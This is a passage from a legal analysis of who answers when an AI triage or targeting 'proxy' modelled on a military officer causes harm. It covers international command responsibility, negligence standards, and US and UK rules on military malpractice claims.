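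Congress wrote a broader rule for trying enemies in the Military Commissions Act of 2009. It treats a superior as a principal in a subordinate's crime if the superior met any of the three knowledge standards and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. These commissions would not normally try an American colonel.

A colonel whose proxy killed someone would more plausibly face a charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors would have to show that the colonel had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and deliberately or negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove that a subordinate committed a war crime, so the court would not have to decide whether a machine can be a subordinate or commit a crime. The punishment is also much lighter. In Britain, by contrast, the International Criminal Court Act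 2001 brought the substance of Article 28 of the Rome Statute into domestic law, including its "should have known" standard.

### Subordinate, weapon or the officer's own act

Command responsibility requires a subordinate. A court could treat a proxy as a subordinate, as equipment that a human uses, or as a way for an officer to act at a distance.

| Reading of the proxy | Who commits the underlying crime | Main difficulty |
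|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | The proxy | It has no guilty mind, and nobody can punish it |
| Means of warfare, or a medical tool | The operator or medic who uses it | If no human makes the decision, there may be no perpetrator |
| The officer's own act | The officer | The officer must personally have had the required intent or knowledge |

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue for the first reading. They want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that a commander has much the same duties towards a system as towards a soldier. The duty to train becomes a duty to design, test and correct the system, and the duty to supervise becomes a duty to monitor it and stop it when necessary. The duty to discipline applies to the people behind the system, because punishing software makes no sense.

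Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets in Gaza. They cite reports that it was right about 90 per cent of the time and that analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mostly checking that the person was male. A human formally approved each target, but the approval meant little. The same problem would arise if tired medics always followed a triage proxy's recommendations. Scharf and Bazzy think command responsibility suits such cases because negligence can be enough, whereas most war crimes require intent or knowledge. They also expect that judges could extend the doctrine to these cases without a new treaty, which states would be unlikely to agree on.

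Buchan and Tsagourias reach a similar conclusion about autonomous cyber weapons. Soldiers make their own decisions but remain subordinates because they work within a system of orders, supervision and correction. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon is in a similar position, although its commander controls it by technical means. They concede that this becomes harder to maintain as weapons become more autonomous.

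Relying on an analogy between a proxy and a subordinate is a weakness at a criminal trial. Article 28 of the Rome Statute concerns crimes committed by "forces", which most naturally means people. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour. Lawyers can dispute whether that rule covers forms of liability as well as crimes, but defence counsel would raise it. Judges would also have to explain why a proxy counts as a subordinate when a guided missile does not.

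Scharf and Bazzy go further than Buchan and Tsagourias in who can count as a commander. They would include developers, procurement officers and operators, since each shapes what the system does. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, most developers and the officials who authorise a weapon. They would include a programmer only in exceptional cases, where the programmer shared real control over the operation with its commander. This narrower view fits the cases better, because the ICTY warned against convicting people whose link to the perpetrators is "absent or too remote". An engineer who tuned a proxy two years ago and can no longer reach it had influence over a death, but not the material ability to prevent it. (Such people may be liable on other grounds.)

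If the proxy is treated as a means of warfare, existing law is enough when a human subordinate uses it criminally. If a medic knows that the proxy puts prisoners last for no medical reason and leaves a treatable prisoner to die on its advice, the medic may have committed a war crime. A colonel who knows this and does nothing is then in the same position as any commander who ignores a soldier's crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that command responsibility covers soldiers who misuse autonomous weapons in this way. The doctrine is much less useful when the proxy decides alone, because there may be no human who made the criminal decision.

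The third reading, which appeals to people who think of the proxy as the officer in another form, works in law only if the officer intended the crime or knew that it would happen. A colonel who loads a profile knowing that treatable prisoners will almost certainly die because of it could be guilty as a perpetrator, just as if the colonel had set a timed bomb. The proxy's resemblance to the colonel doesn't matter, because the colonel would be equally guilty if the profile came from a stranger.

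The proxy's resemblance to an officer also doesn't prove that the officer had a guilty mind. Suppose a surgeon said in a hypothetical that a comrade should be treated before a prisoner, and a year later the proxy makes the same choice with real people. The surgeon's answer shows a tendency, perhaps a bad one, but not an intention to let that particular prisoner die or knowledge that it would happen. No court has considered whether resemblance can establish intent, but the rules on intent make the argument unlikely to succeed.

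The safest reading of existing law is therefore that a proxy that advises people is a means of warfare. If the proxy decides without them, treating it as a digital subordinate would give prosecutors more grounds for holding the commander responsible, but so far this is only a proposal by scholars.

### A crime without a guilty mind

Most of a proxy's mistakes would not be crimes. A surgeon who misjudges internal bleeding has not committed a war crime, and the same mistake by a proxy would not be one either. Command responsibility becomes relevant when, for example, someone deliberately leaves a treatable prisoner to die or directs an attack at civilians. These crimes require intent or knowledge, and critics of digital subordinates argue that software has neither.

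Buchan and Tsagourias offer two replies. The bolder one is that a machine might meet the Rome Statute's definition of knowledge, which is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. On this view, a weapon detects its target, and its code treats the target's destruction as certain. This reading stretches a definition written for people, and Buchan and Tsagourias prefer another argument.

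They propose that, for command responsibility, a crime should mean the forbidden act, whatever the perpetrator's state of mind. They note that commanders must step in before a crime is complete and need not know which soldier is responsible. They argue that a commander who fails to stop a soldier from killing civilians remains liable even if mental impairment excuses the soldier. But if the soldier kills a civilian in lawful self-defence, the commander had no wrongful act to prevent. On this view, a machine that kills civilians resembles the impaired soldier, because the killing is wrongful even though nobody can blame the killer.

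The impaired soldier is their best example, but it doesn't cover every crime. An attack that kills civilians because of an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime, so the attacker's state of mind is part of what makes an attack criminal. Triage depends even more on reasons, because treating a prisoner after a comrade is unlawful only if the reason wasn't medical.

Investigators could fill part of this gap by testing the system on matched cases, which can show that it used a forbidden ground whether or not it has anything like a mind. But the tests would not show that anyone meant the prisoner to die or knew that the prisoner would. Prosecutors would still have to persuade the court that the forbidden act alone is enough, and no court appears to have accepted that for a machine.

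The objection about punishment is easier to answer. Article 28 requires commanders to prevent *or repress* crimes, and according to Buchan and Tsagourias, the trial judges in Bemba's case read "repress" to include subduing, restraining and holding back. A commander can do all of these to a proxy by repairing it or taking it out of use. If a technician secretly edited the profile to put prisoners last, the commander can also report the technician. In that case the technician is a human subordinate with a guilty mind, and the proxy is again only a tool.

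### Control over a proxy

Courts infer effective control from practical powers. A digest by the Case Matrix Network lists the authority to issue orders, whether people obeyed them, and the authority to enforce discipline. The trial judges in Bemba added the power to replace subordinates and withdraw them from the field. For a proxy, the nearest equivalents are the powers to change its profile, limit it to making recommendations, and switch it off.

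A deploying commander will usually have these powers, but may lack them in practice if a contractor holds the only administrator password or the proxy runs at an outpost that has lost contact with headquarters. Buchan and Tsagourias use the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. It ran on an isolated network, so whoever released it could not call it back. They doubt that anyone has effective control over such a weapon, but add that a reasonable commander would not release a weapon unless they could control it or reliably predict what it would do.

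A commander can control a proxy without understanding it. They may be able to disconnect it, for example, with no idea why it ranked two casualties as it did. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon which carries out an instruction in an unexpected way is not disobedient, because it is still processing the commander's order. They would find no effective control over a "rogue" system that pursued its own goal outside the commander's framework. Drift after an unannounced software update looks more like the unexpected execution of an order than the pursuit of a separate goal, so the commander would probably still have control, and the dispute would be about knowledge. This is an inference, and a defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the company which changed the software had taken over some of the control.

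A proxy may rank a casualty in a second, before anyone can intervene, so the commander might escape liability for the first unlawful decision if nothing had suggested it was coming. After someone reports that decision, though, the commander can stop the proxy from making the same one about the next prisoner.

### What the commander has to do

Buchan and Tsagourias list many precautions for autonomous weapons, including testing, limits on time and place, protection against tampering, and real-time supervision. Commanders need to understand the weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law, but they do not have to find every defect in millions of lines of code. They may let software updates install automatically only if they exclude updates that could undermine compliance. A hospital that runs its proxy on a commercial service with no fixed version would have trouble meeting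 that condition.

The ICC's appeals judges held in Bemba (2018) that a commander's duty to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" does not require every conceivable measure. Commanders may consider the effect on operations and choose the least disruptive measure that they can reasonably expect to work. Before convicting, trial judges must also specify what the commander should have done, rather than compare the crimes with a list of measures that look obvious in hindsight.

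Suppose 40 casualties are on their way to a hospital when the colonel learns that the proxy has twice put prisoners last without a medical reason. Shutting it down might delay care for everyone, so the colonel could instead restrict it to recommendations and have a clinician check every prisoner's place in the queue. Those measures could well be enough under the Bemba judgment. Emailing the contractor and waiting a week would be hard to defend.

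A proxy also weakens some excuses. The appeals judges gave weight to Bemba's difficulties as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, where his investigators depended on local cooperation. A colonel who can disable a proxy from a laptop has no comparable difficulty, at least if the staff have practised triage without it. Because the duty depends on what a commander can do, a court is more likely to expect a commander to switch off a proxy if doing so is easy.

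The judges also held that a measure is not inadequate merely because the commander wanted to protect the troops' reputation. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter if a colonel suspends a proxy mainly because it carries the colonel's name.

A commander may prefer to hand the problem to independent reviewers. According to an extract from the judgment in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), courts cannot fault a commander's measures merely because they were carried out imperfectly, and a commander must leave an independent inquiry free to do its work. This should protect a colonel whose reviewers investigate properly but miss a bias. It gives less protection to a colonel who keeps the proxy running unchanged during the investigation, since the colonel could have restricted it.

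One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the majority set the bar for commanders "quite low", although Article 28 requires *all* necessary measures. The vote was three to two, so a future bench might be stricter. The majority also had concerns about the findings on Bemba's control and knowledge but did not rule on them, so the case offers little guidance on those elements.

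### Whether the failure caused the crime

Article 28 covers crimes committed "as a result of" a commander's failure to exercise proper control. The ICTY's case law did not require causation, and the ICC's judges have disagreed about it. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, Bemba's trial judges thought it would be enough that the crimes would not have happened without the failure. Other judges required a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes, and two appeal judges thought no causal link was needed.

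The disagreement is partly about what the commander is guilty of. If commanders share the guilt for their subordinates' crimes, they should presumably have contributed to those crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the ICTY's view that commanders answer for neglecting their own duty, in proportion to the gravity of the crimes. On their view, being able to prevent a crime and failing to do so is enough. A commander who notices a fault in the code and does not correct it would meet that test.

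If a court does require proof of causation, it could be easier to get for a proxy than for a human subordinate, because engineers can rerun a proxy's decision with a corrected profile, while nobody can rerun a soldier's decision with better training. If the faulty profile puts a certain prisoner last for treatment in 90 of 100 runs and the corrected one does so in 20, the failure to correct the profile very probably changed the order of treatment.

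Proving that it also caused the death is harder. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with the prisoner's wounds die if treated last and 10 per cent die if treated promptly, and that anyone who would die after prompt treatment would also die if treated last. One in six of those who die after being treated last would therefore have died even with prompt treatment. For a prisoner who came last and died, the chance of dying under the corrected profile is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6, or about 33 per cent. The prisoner would probably have lived, but a court could still acquit if it required proof of that beyond reasonable doubt.

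### The profile as a warning

According to the ICTY, a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission, may already have the required knowledge. The judges also cited a Red Cross commentary that includes subordinates' character traits among the relevant information. This example of notice fits a proxy well because a profile is a written, numerical record of such traits, and the commander can have it before the proxy makes its first decision.

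If the profile gives comrades high priority over prisoners, the commander has a warning of unlawful triage. This is an inference, since no tribunal has ruled on such a document, but it is a fairly small step from existing law if a court accepts the proxy as a subordinate. If the proxy is only a tool, the commander can still learn from the profile what will happen when medics follow the proxy's advice.

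Many profiles would give a commander no notice of crimes, because they contain only preferences on which competent officers may lawfully differ. An error rate does not give notice of crimes either, because an honest mistake about a target is not a war crime. If a system like Lavender were wrong about one name in ten, however, that would be a strong reason to check its names more carefully.

A drift report can be a clearer warning because it describes decisions the proxy has made. A fall in the alignment score from 0.98 to 0.90 does not suggest a crime, but a finding that prisoners waited longer for treatment than friendly soldiers with the same wounds does. The finding does not have to be statistically significant, because the ICTY requires only information that calls for further inquiry. A difference that chance alone would produce 7 per cent of the time might therefore be enough to oblige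 the commander to order a larger test. A commander who orders the test promptly, restricts the proxy in the meantime and reasonably accepts a reassuring result has a good defence.

The ICTY held that the information in a report need only have been available to the commander, so an unopened attachment could count. But prosecutors must prove that it was available. In the case of Théoneste Bagosora, a senior Rwandan defence official during the 1994 genocide, the trial judges found it hard to believe that he had not received reports like those reaching UN peacekeepers. The appeals judges dismissed this as speculation, according to a second digest by the Case Matrix Network. If engineers keep a drift report on their own server and never send it to the colonel, its existence alone will not show that the colonel had notice under the ICTY's standard.

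Buchan and Tsagourias would not infer a commander's knowledge from a weapon's reports if the reports were unintelligible or too large to manage. A nightly file of 10,000 triage scores might therefore not be enough to show that a colonel knew what was in it. But Buchan and Tsagourias also hold that commanders cannot plead ignorance of technology, so the colonel should at least ask for a summary.

### The officer who has moved on

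A surgeon who has left the hospital normally has no effective control over the proxy, because the surgeon cannot switch it off, change its profile or discipline the people who use it. It is settled law that command responsibility requires effective control. A straightforward inference is that the surgeon is not responsible as a commander for what the proxy does afterwards.

The staff may still treat the proxy's output as the surgeon's word, but Buchan and Tsagourias note that international courts have consistently refused to treat influence, however strong, as control. The answer would be different if the surgeon had kept a working administrator account and the hospital still acted on the surgeon's instructions. A former commander might control a proxy without a formal appointment, as Mucić controlled his camp.

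If the proxy committed what a court accepted as crimes while the surgeon was in command, and the surgeon knew and did nothing, moving to another post is no defence. A surgeon who set up the proxy intending prisoners to die after the handover could also be guilty as a perpetrator.

International tribunals have held that a new commander is not criminally responsible for failing to punish crimes that subordinates committed before the commander took over, although the ICTY's appeals judges were divided when they decided this in 2003. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with the rule. They think a new commander who learns of past crimes involving a weapon should have a duty to reassess, reprogram or withdraw it.

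This dispute matters less for proxies than for soldiers, because an unchanged proxy is likely to treat the next similar prisoner the same way, while a soldier who committed a crime last year may never commit another. A successor who finds old violations in the log therefore has notice of future ones. If the proxy then repeats them, the successor's liability would rest on the new crimes, and the rule about old ones would give no protection. This conclusion is also an inference, and it depends on a court accepting that the proxy's acts can be crimes or finding a human subordinate who committed them.

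### Running a copy of somebody else

The fact that a proxy was modeled on a colonel would rarely prove that the colonel knew what it was about to do. Buchan and Tsagourias note that if the evidence of knowledge is indirect, guilty knowledge must be the only reasonable inference. A colonel who knows that they resent prisoners has a reason to expect the same bias from a faithful proxy, but people can be unaware of their own biases, and the copy may be less faithful than it looks.

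A successor running a predecessor's proxy cannot rely even on that self-knowledge, and may know the predecessor only through the profile. Under "had reason to know", that ignorance could be a defence if the profile and the handover notes showed no sign of trouble. Under "should have known", it is a much weaker defence. Buchan and Tsagourias expect a reasonable commander to learn a weapon's capabilities and limits and not to deploy it untested. A commander who understands a proxy less well should therefore do more to investigate it before switching it on.

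For a successor, that would mean at least reading the profile and the drift reports, asking the predecessor about anything odd, and seeing the proxy's results on matched cases involving prisoners and civilians. If the hospital cannot produce those records, the successor can refuse to use the proxy until someone has retested it. A successor who accepts it unexamined because the old colonel was a fine surgeon knows hardly anything about how the software will treat a prisoner.

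## Who is liable when a proxy decides on treatment

Even if a proxy's mistake is not a crime, the people who relied on it may have been negligent, which is the civil law's term for carelessly causing harm.

Suppose a medic follows a proxy's advice to treat a casualty last, and the casualty bleeds to death while waiting. To win damages, the family would have to prove that the medic owed the casualty care (duty), that a reasonably competent medic would have acted differently (breach), that the casualty would otherwise have lived (causation), and that the law compensates the loss (damage). A medic clearly owes a duty to the casualties in front of them, so the argument would mostly be about breach and causation.

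Causation is hard to prove in triage because many casualties might have died anyway. In the English case *Gregg v Scott*, a doctor's delay reduced a cancer patient's chance of a cure from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected the claim in 2005 by three votes to two, because the patient probably would not have been cured even with prompt treatment. The Pentagon's rules for claims by its own personnel, in eCFR's *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (2021), do allow payment for a substantial lost chance, in proportion to the chance lost. On the simplest reading, a patient who lost the same 17 percentage points would receive 17 per cent of full damages.

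### What counts as reasonable when forty casualties arrive

The standard of care is the skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances. Under the Pentagon's rules, the comparison is with other clinicians in the same field and a comparable setting, and a military setting and its resources can affect the standard. English judges take a similar approach. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a 1986 case about a premature baby, Lord Justice Mustill wanted full allowance made for staff working in "battle conditions", and thought courts should not lightly find negligence when someone forced to do too many things at once gets one of them wrong.

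Many American states have plans for "crisis standards of care", which shift the aim from doing the best for each patient to doing the best for all patients with the resources available. Whether a plan also protects clinicians from lawsuits depends on the state. Even without a plan, a surgeon who leaves a dying casualty untreated to save two others has probably met the standard of care. A medic who mixes up two casualties' tags may not have, because a shortage of surgeons doesn't explain the mistake.

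A proxy can also raise the standard. If software can reassess fifty casualties every ten minutes, a hospital will find it harder to argue that nobody had time to notice one of them getting worse.

### The medic and the supervising physician

A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (Solaiman and Cohen, eds., 2024) considers a doctor choosing between a standard migraine drug and an unproven one after an AI system has recommended one of them. Under ordinary American malpractice law, whatever the AI recommended, a doctor who prescribes the standard drug is usually safe from liability, and one who prescribes the unproven drug and harms the patient is usually liable. The same reasoning gives the following results for a medic whose patient has come to harm.

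| | Medic follows the proxy | Medic overrides the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy recommends accepted care** | Probably not negligent | Probably negligent, if the medic's alternative was not accepted care |
| **Proxy recommends something else** | Probably negligent | Probably not negligent, if the medic gave accepted care |

This gives clinicians a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. According to the chapter, that will change as following AI advice becomes normal practice in some fields, though probably slowly. Ordinary people may already be more forgiving. In a 2,000-person study described in the chapter, mock jurors generally thought it reasonable for a doctor to follow an AI's unorthodox advice, even when the patient was injured. However, judges and expert witnesses limit how far jurors can act on such intuitions.

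The table fits triage imperfectly because medics can often treat casualties in more than one acceptable order. If competent medics could reasonably have put either casualty first, neither following nor overriding the proxy was negligent.

Civilian crews already face this question. *Artificial intelligence in pre-hospital emergency medicine in Israel* (Waitzman and Abramowitz, 2026) describes AI tools that Israeli ambulance services and hospitals already use for triage and dispatch, including one that predicts cardiac arrest during transport. Waitzman and Abramowitz find no binding Israeli standard that divides responsibility between the crew, their employer and the vendor when paramedics follow or override an alert. They worry that some crews will follow the system to protect themselves from blame and others will avoid it out of fear.

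In *Wilsher*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, but asked a senior colleague to check the work. The Court of Appeal held that the junior had done enough by asking, and that the senior doctor, who missed the error, had been negligent. A medic might argue from this that consulting the colonel's proxy was as good as consulting the colonel, but the senior doctor could examine the baby and the X-ray. A proxy tuned on the colonel's priorities may have none of the colonel's skill at spotting a casualty in trouble, so relying on it for a diagnosis is much less reasonable than relying on it to apply the hospital's priorities.

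Courts would generally still compare a medic who uses a proxy with other medics, rather than with surgeons. But under *Wilsher*, the standard depends on the post rather than the experience of the person in it, so a hospital that puts a medic in a surgeon's post can't expect the court to apply a lower standard because a proxy was there to help.

The supervising physician is responsible for the quality of the supervision, which would include making sure that medics know what the proxy was tuned to do, when to distrust it and whom to call. A physician who knew that the proxy had never been tested on burns and let medics use it for burns might well be negligent even if the medics were not. If a medic ignores sensible limits that the physician set, that alone does not make the physician negligent, though the employer may still have to pay for the medic's mistake.

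In *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), the national ethics councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy explain why a human check can become a formality. If a system certified as highly accurate gives only a conclusion, a clinician who disagrees and turns out to be wrong risks liability, so agreeing is safer. The councils want clinicians to receive enough of the system's reasoning to challenge it. For a proxy, that would mean showing the medic, for example, that it put a casualty last because the estimated chance of survival was low, not only that the colonel would have done the same.

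### Whether being copied creates a duty to the patient

No court is known to have decided whether a clinician owes a duty to patients treated by an AI system that copies the clinician's judgment. The closest comparisons are teaching, writing protocols and giving remote advice.

A professor of surgery influences the treatment of thousands of patients through former students, but doesn't ordinarily owe those patients a duty. A professor who supervises a trainee's operation does owe the patient a duty, because the professor has taken on responsibility for that particular patient.

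People who write rules for others are more exposed to liability. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court held that a trade association owed a duty to a man who had caught HIV from a transfusion. The association set standards that blood banks across the country followed, though it had not supplied the blood. A surgeon who drafts a protocol for one hospital has far less influence, and the hospital that adopts the protocol would normally be liable for it.

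American courts disagree about whether a doctor who gives advice remotely owes the patient a duty. In *Reynolds v. Decatur Memorial Hospital* (1996), an Illinois appeals court found that a specialist who had informally discussed a child's case with the treating doctor by telephone owed the child no duty. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner had telephoned a hospital doctor, Richard Dinter, about admitting a patient, who was not admitted and died of an infection. Dinter had never met or treated the patient, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that he could owe her a duty because he could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his decision.

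A surgeon who only answered probes is most like the professor, because the answers were about invented casualties and other people decided how to use them. A surgeon who tests the finished proxy and certifies it for use in a particular hospital is closer to the blood-bank association, because medics will foreseeably rely on the certificate. If the surgeon is also on call and reviews the proxy's ranking of that night's casualties, the case resembles *Warren*, and the surgeon probably owes those casualties an ordinary duty of care.

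A surgeon therefore probably owes no duty merely because a proxy copies their judgment, but might owe one if they vouch for the copy. That duty would be to take reasonable care over the certificate, and would not make the surgeon liable for each of the proxy's rankings as if the surgeon had made it. An English court would probably reach a similar result by asking whether the surgeon had assumed responsibility for the patients, though this too is an inference.

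### "What a respected surgeon would have done"

A hospital may defend a proxy's decision by arguing that a respected surgeon would have made the same one. Courts have been suspicious of such arguments since at least 1837, when an English court decided *Vaughan v Menlove*. A man had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and been warned that it could catch fire. He said he would chance it, and the haystack caught fire and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his judgment, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person.

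Clinicians have somewhat more protection. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that judges can reject a body of opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis. Many American states similarly protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of the profession. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence judges, approved a summary of malpractice law that relies less on customary practice, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). Under all these rules, the colonel's opinion is relevant only as evidence of what reasonable surgeons do.

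Competent surgeons can disagree about whether to operate on a casualty with a 12 per cent chance of hidden internal bleeding, because they differ on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to waste a place in surgery. If both views are common, it is reasonable for a proxy to give the place to someone else, whichever surgeon it copies. But if the colonel it copies considers the two mistakes equally bad, the proxy will pass over every casualty whose chance of bleeding is below 50 per cent. Few surgeons would defend that threshold, and the colonel's reputation wouldn't make it reasonable.

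The defence is also hard to prove, because even a high alignment score doesn't establish what the colonel would have done for this casualty. The colonel could testify that their decision would have been the same, but might be more willing to say so to protect their reputation. The family could call another surgeon to disagree.

A family could try the same argument in reverse against a medic who overrode the proxy, claiming that the medic ignored a recommendation for surgery from an excellent surgeon's copy. This should fail for the same reason. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics that an AI's output could be evidence of the standard of care only if the AI had become the standard. The law also requires the medic to be competent, not to match an exceptional surgeon.

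### Who can sue in the United States

In the United States, most claims over a proxy in a field hospital would fail before anyone considered whether the treatment was negligent.

Patients generally can't sue a military clinician personally. Under Section 1089 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a claim against the government is the only remedy for malpractice by doctors, nurses and supporting medical staff acting within their duties. The section also covers "clinical studies and investigations", so it probably protects a surgeon who answers probes as part of a military study. It may not protect a surgeon who later certifies a proxy as a private consultant to the company that sells it. The Pentagon can also insure clinicians posted abroad or promise to cover damages awarded against them, which matters if a patient sues in a foreign court.

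A claim against the government faces further obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but Title 28 of the U.S. Code excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war. The foreign-country exception would block a lawsuit over an American field hospital abroad, even one far from any fighting. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), parents whose child suffered brain damage at birth in an Army hospital in Italy sued the obstetrician because the exception prevented them from suing the government. The Supreme Court held that another law protecting federal employees generally made the obstetrician immune too.

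Service members face an additional bar, the *Feres* doctrine. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue under the Act for injuries "incident to service". Two of the three claims it rejected were about malpractice by Army surgeons, as Justice Clarence Thomas later noted. In one, a surgeon had left a towel inside a soldier.

Judges have criticised the *Feres* doctrine for decades. In February 2025, according to Law360's *Ryan G. Carter, et al., Petitioners v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a reservist left paralysed by surgery at a military hospital. That November, it declined to hear *Beck v. United States* (2025), about an airman killed by a distracted government driver while riding home for lunch. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought *Feres* hard to justify but left it to Congress to change, while Justice Thomas wanted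 to hear the case. One argument for the doctrine is that lawsuits would lead judges to second-guess military decisions. That argument is weak for a traffic accident but much stronger for a dispute about how a colonel's proxy ranked casualties.

In 2020 Congress created an alternative, section 2733a of the U.S. Code, which lets service members file malpractice claims with the Pentagon, normally within two years. A representative can file if the patient has died, but relatives can't claim for their own losses. The claim must concern care at a fixed military hospital or clinic. The regulations exclude care in the field, at battalion aid stations, on ships and planes, and in deployed settings, the places where an army would most want a triage proxy.

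Even in a fixed hospital, the rules fit a proxy poorly. The claimant has to identify a negligent human provider, and software that decided alone isn't one. The claimant could argue that somebody was careless to let it decide. The *Research Handbook* chapter suggests that in civilian cases, a patient might treat a hospital's choice of AI system like its choice of a doctor, and sue the hospital for choosing badly. But the military rules exclude claims over negligent credentialing, defective products, and the department's policy decisions about triage. The Pentagon could argue that adopting the colonel's profile was such a decision, which would leave only claims that staff used the profile carelessly.

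Claimants would also find it hard to get evidence. Under the eCFR rules, they can demand their own records but no other documents from the other side, and medical quality assurance records are confidential. A hospital that ran its drift tests as quality assurance could therefore use the results to assess a claim without showing them to the claimant. Since 2023 the Pentagon has had to explain in detail why it refused a claim and hand over the expert reports behind the decision, but not the quality assurance records. Its own lawyers decide appeals, and no court can review the outcome.

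### Who can sue in the United Kingdom

British soldiers can sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence. An earlier statute prevented most such claims until the *Crown Proceedings (Armed Forces) Act 1987* removed the bar. A minister can restore the bar by order for warlike operations abroad or a national emergency, but only for acts after the order takes effect. According to the 2013 judgment in *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, no minister had yet done so.

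The ministry can also rely on combat immunity, under which the armed forces owe no duty of care during active operations against an enemy. In *Smith*, the UK Supreme Court considered claims over soldiers hit by fire from another British tank in Iraq and soldiers killed in lightly armoured Land Rovers. The claimants mostly blamed earlier decisions about equipment and training. By four votes to three, the court let the negligence claims go ahead. It held that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly and does not cover planning and preparation, when "there is time to think things through, to plan and to exercise judgment".

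Combat immunity would probably cover a medic's use of the proxy under fire, but probably not choosing the proxy, tuning it or training medics to use it, because those look like decisions about equipment. A hospital some distance from the fighting falls between these cases, and a court would consider how close the danger was. Lord Hope, who gave the main judgment, also thought that the more high-level decisions had constrained the choices of people in the field, the harder it was to blame them. A medic whose headquarters had imposed the proxy could use that argument, which would direct the claim back towards headquarters.

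Civilians can sue too. In *Bici v Ministry of Defence* (2004), the High Court held that British soldiers on peacekeeping duty in Kosovo owed a duty of care to civilians they had shot. For claims from operations abroad, the *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Act 2021* stops judges in most cases from extending the time limit beyond six years.

### Three patients in the same hospital

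If the same proxy delays treatment for three patients in a field hospital abroad, each patient's rights depend on who that patient is and who runs the hospital.

| Patient | American hospital | British hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier of the hospital's own forces | No malpractice claim; disability or death benefits | Negligence claim against the ministry, unless combat immunity applies |
| Local civilian | Administrative claim, normally up to $100,000 | Negligence claim, with the same limit |
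| Prisoner of war | No reliable route to damages | A claim is possible in principle, but faces more objections |

A local civilian treated at an American military hospital may have a stronger claim against it than an American soldier would. Section 2734 of the U.S. Code, which was meant to maintain friendly relations, lets military claims commissions pay inhabitants of foreign countries for injuries that the armed forces cause. It generally excludes harm from combat, but a delay in surgery probably doesn't count as combat harm.

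The prisoner is worst off. The same law excludes nationals of a country at war with the United States unless officials find them friendly, which a captured enemy soldier will rarely be. In Britain, the government could rely on combat immunity and also argue that courts should not award damages for some acts of state abroad. The Third Geneva Convention makes the detaining state responsible for how it treats prisoners. It lets them complain about their conditions and requires an official inquiry if another person may have caused a prisoner's death, but it provides no ready route to damages for bad medical care. The Geneva Conventions still require medics to give the prisoner equal priority.

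### Where the blame collects

Few lawsuits show how courts will treat medical AI. Deepika Srivastava, an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics in October 2025 that no documented American malpractice case had centred on AI. Claims often surface years after treatment, so the lack of cases reveals little about how often AI has harmed patients.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) predict in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians will absorb blame much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. A British patient who sues the company behind an AI system has to prove a defect in opaque software, which is slow and expensive. It is easier to argue that the doctor should have known better, and the doctor's employer can afford to pay. The employer's liability depends on finding the doctor at fault, even though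 the doctor may have had no say in buying the system and no way to understand its advice. In focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, which Medical Economics also describes, participants generally accepted that final responsibility would remain theirs.

The argument applies to British military medics with little change. It applies differently to American medics, because section 1089 protects them from paying damages and most patients in a field hospital can't sue anyway. They can still be blamed through professional discipline, which doesn't depend on the patient's right to sue.

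An American military hospital can restrict or withdraw a doctor's permission to treat patients there, and report the doctor to a national database and the state that issued their licence. If the Pentagon finds malpractice or pays a claim under the 2020 route, it must notify the Defense Health Agency within 30 days. British military doctors, like civilian ones, are registered with the General Medical Council, and a tribunal can suspend them or remove them from the register. Combat medics often have no licence of that kind, but the army can stop them from treating patients.

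A regulator can also discipline the modelled surgeon more easily than a court can hold the surgeon liable, because the regulator doesn't need to establish that the surgeon owed a duty to the casualty who died. It can ask whether the surgeon certified a proxy without testing it, or knew that the proxy was making dangerous choices and told nobody. A surgeon who refused to certify the proxy, and reported its faults after learning of them, would have a good answer to both questions. The medic on duty that night may find it harder to mount a defence, because the medic's name is on the casualty's chart regardless of what headquarters decided about the proxy.

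## Who else may answer, and where nobody does

Someone who is not liable for failing to supervise may still be answerable for a death if they used the proxy to commit a crime, helped another person commit one, or neglected a military duty. A contractor may have to pay damages, and a state may owe reparation to another state. Some deaths still fall outside all of these routes, and nobody answers for them.

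### Committing, ordering and helping

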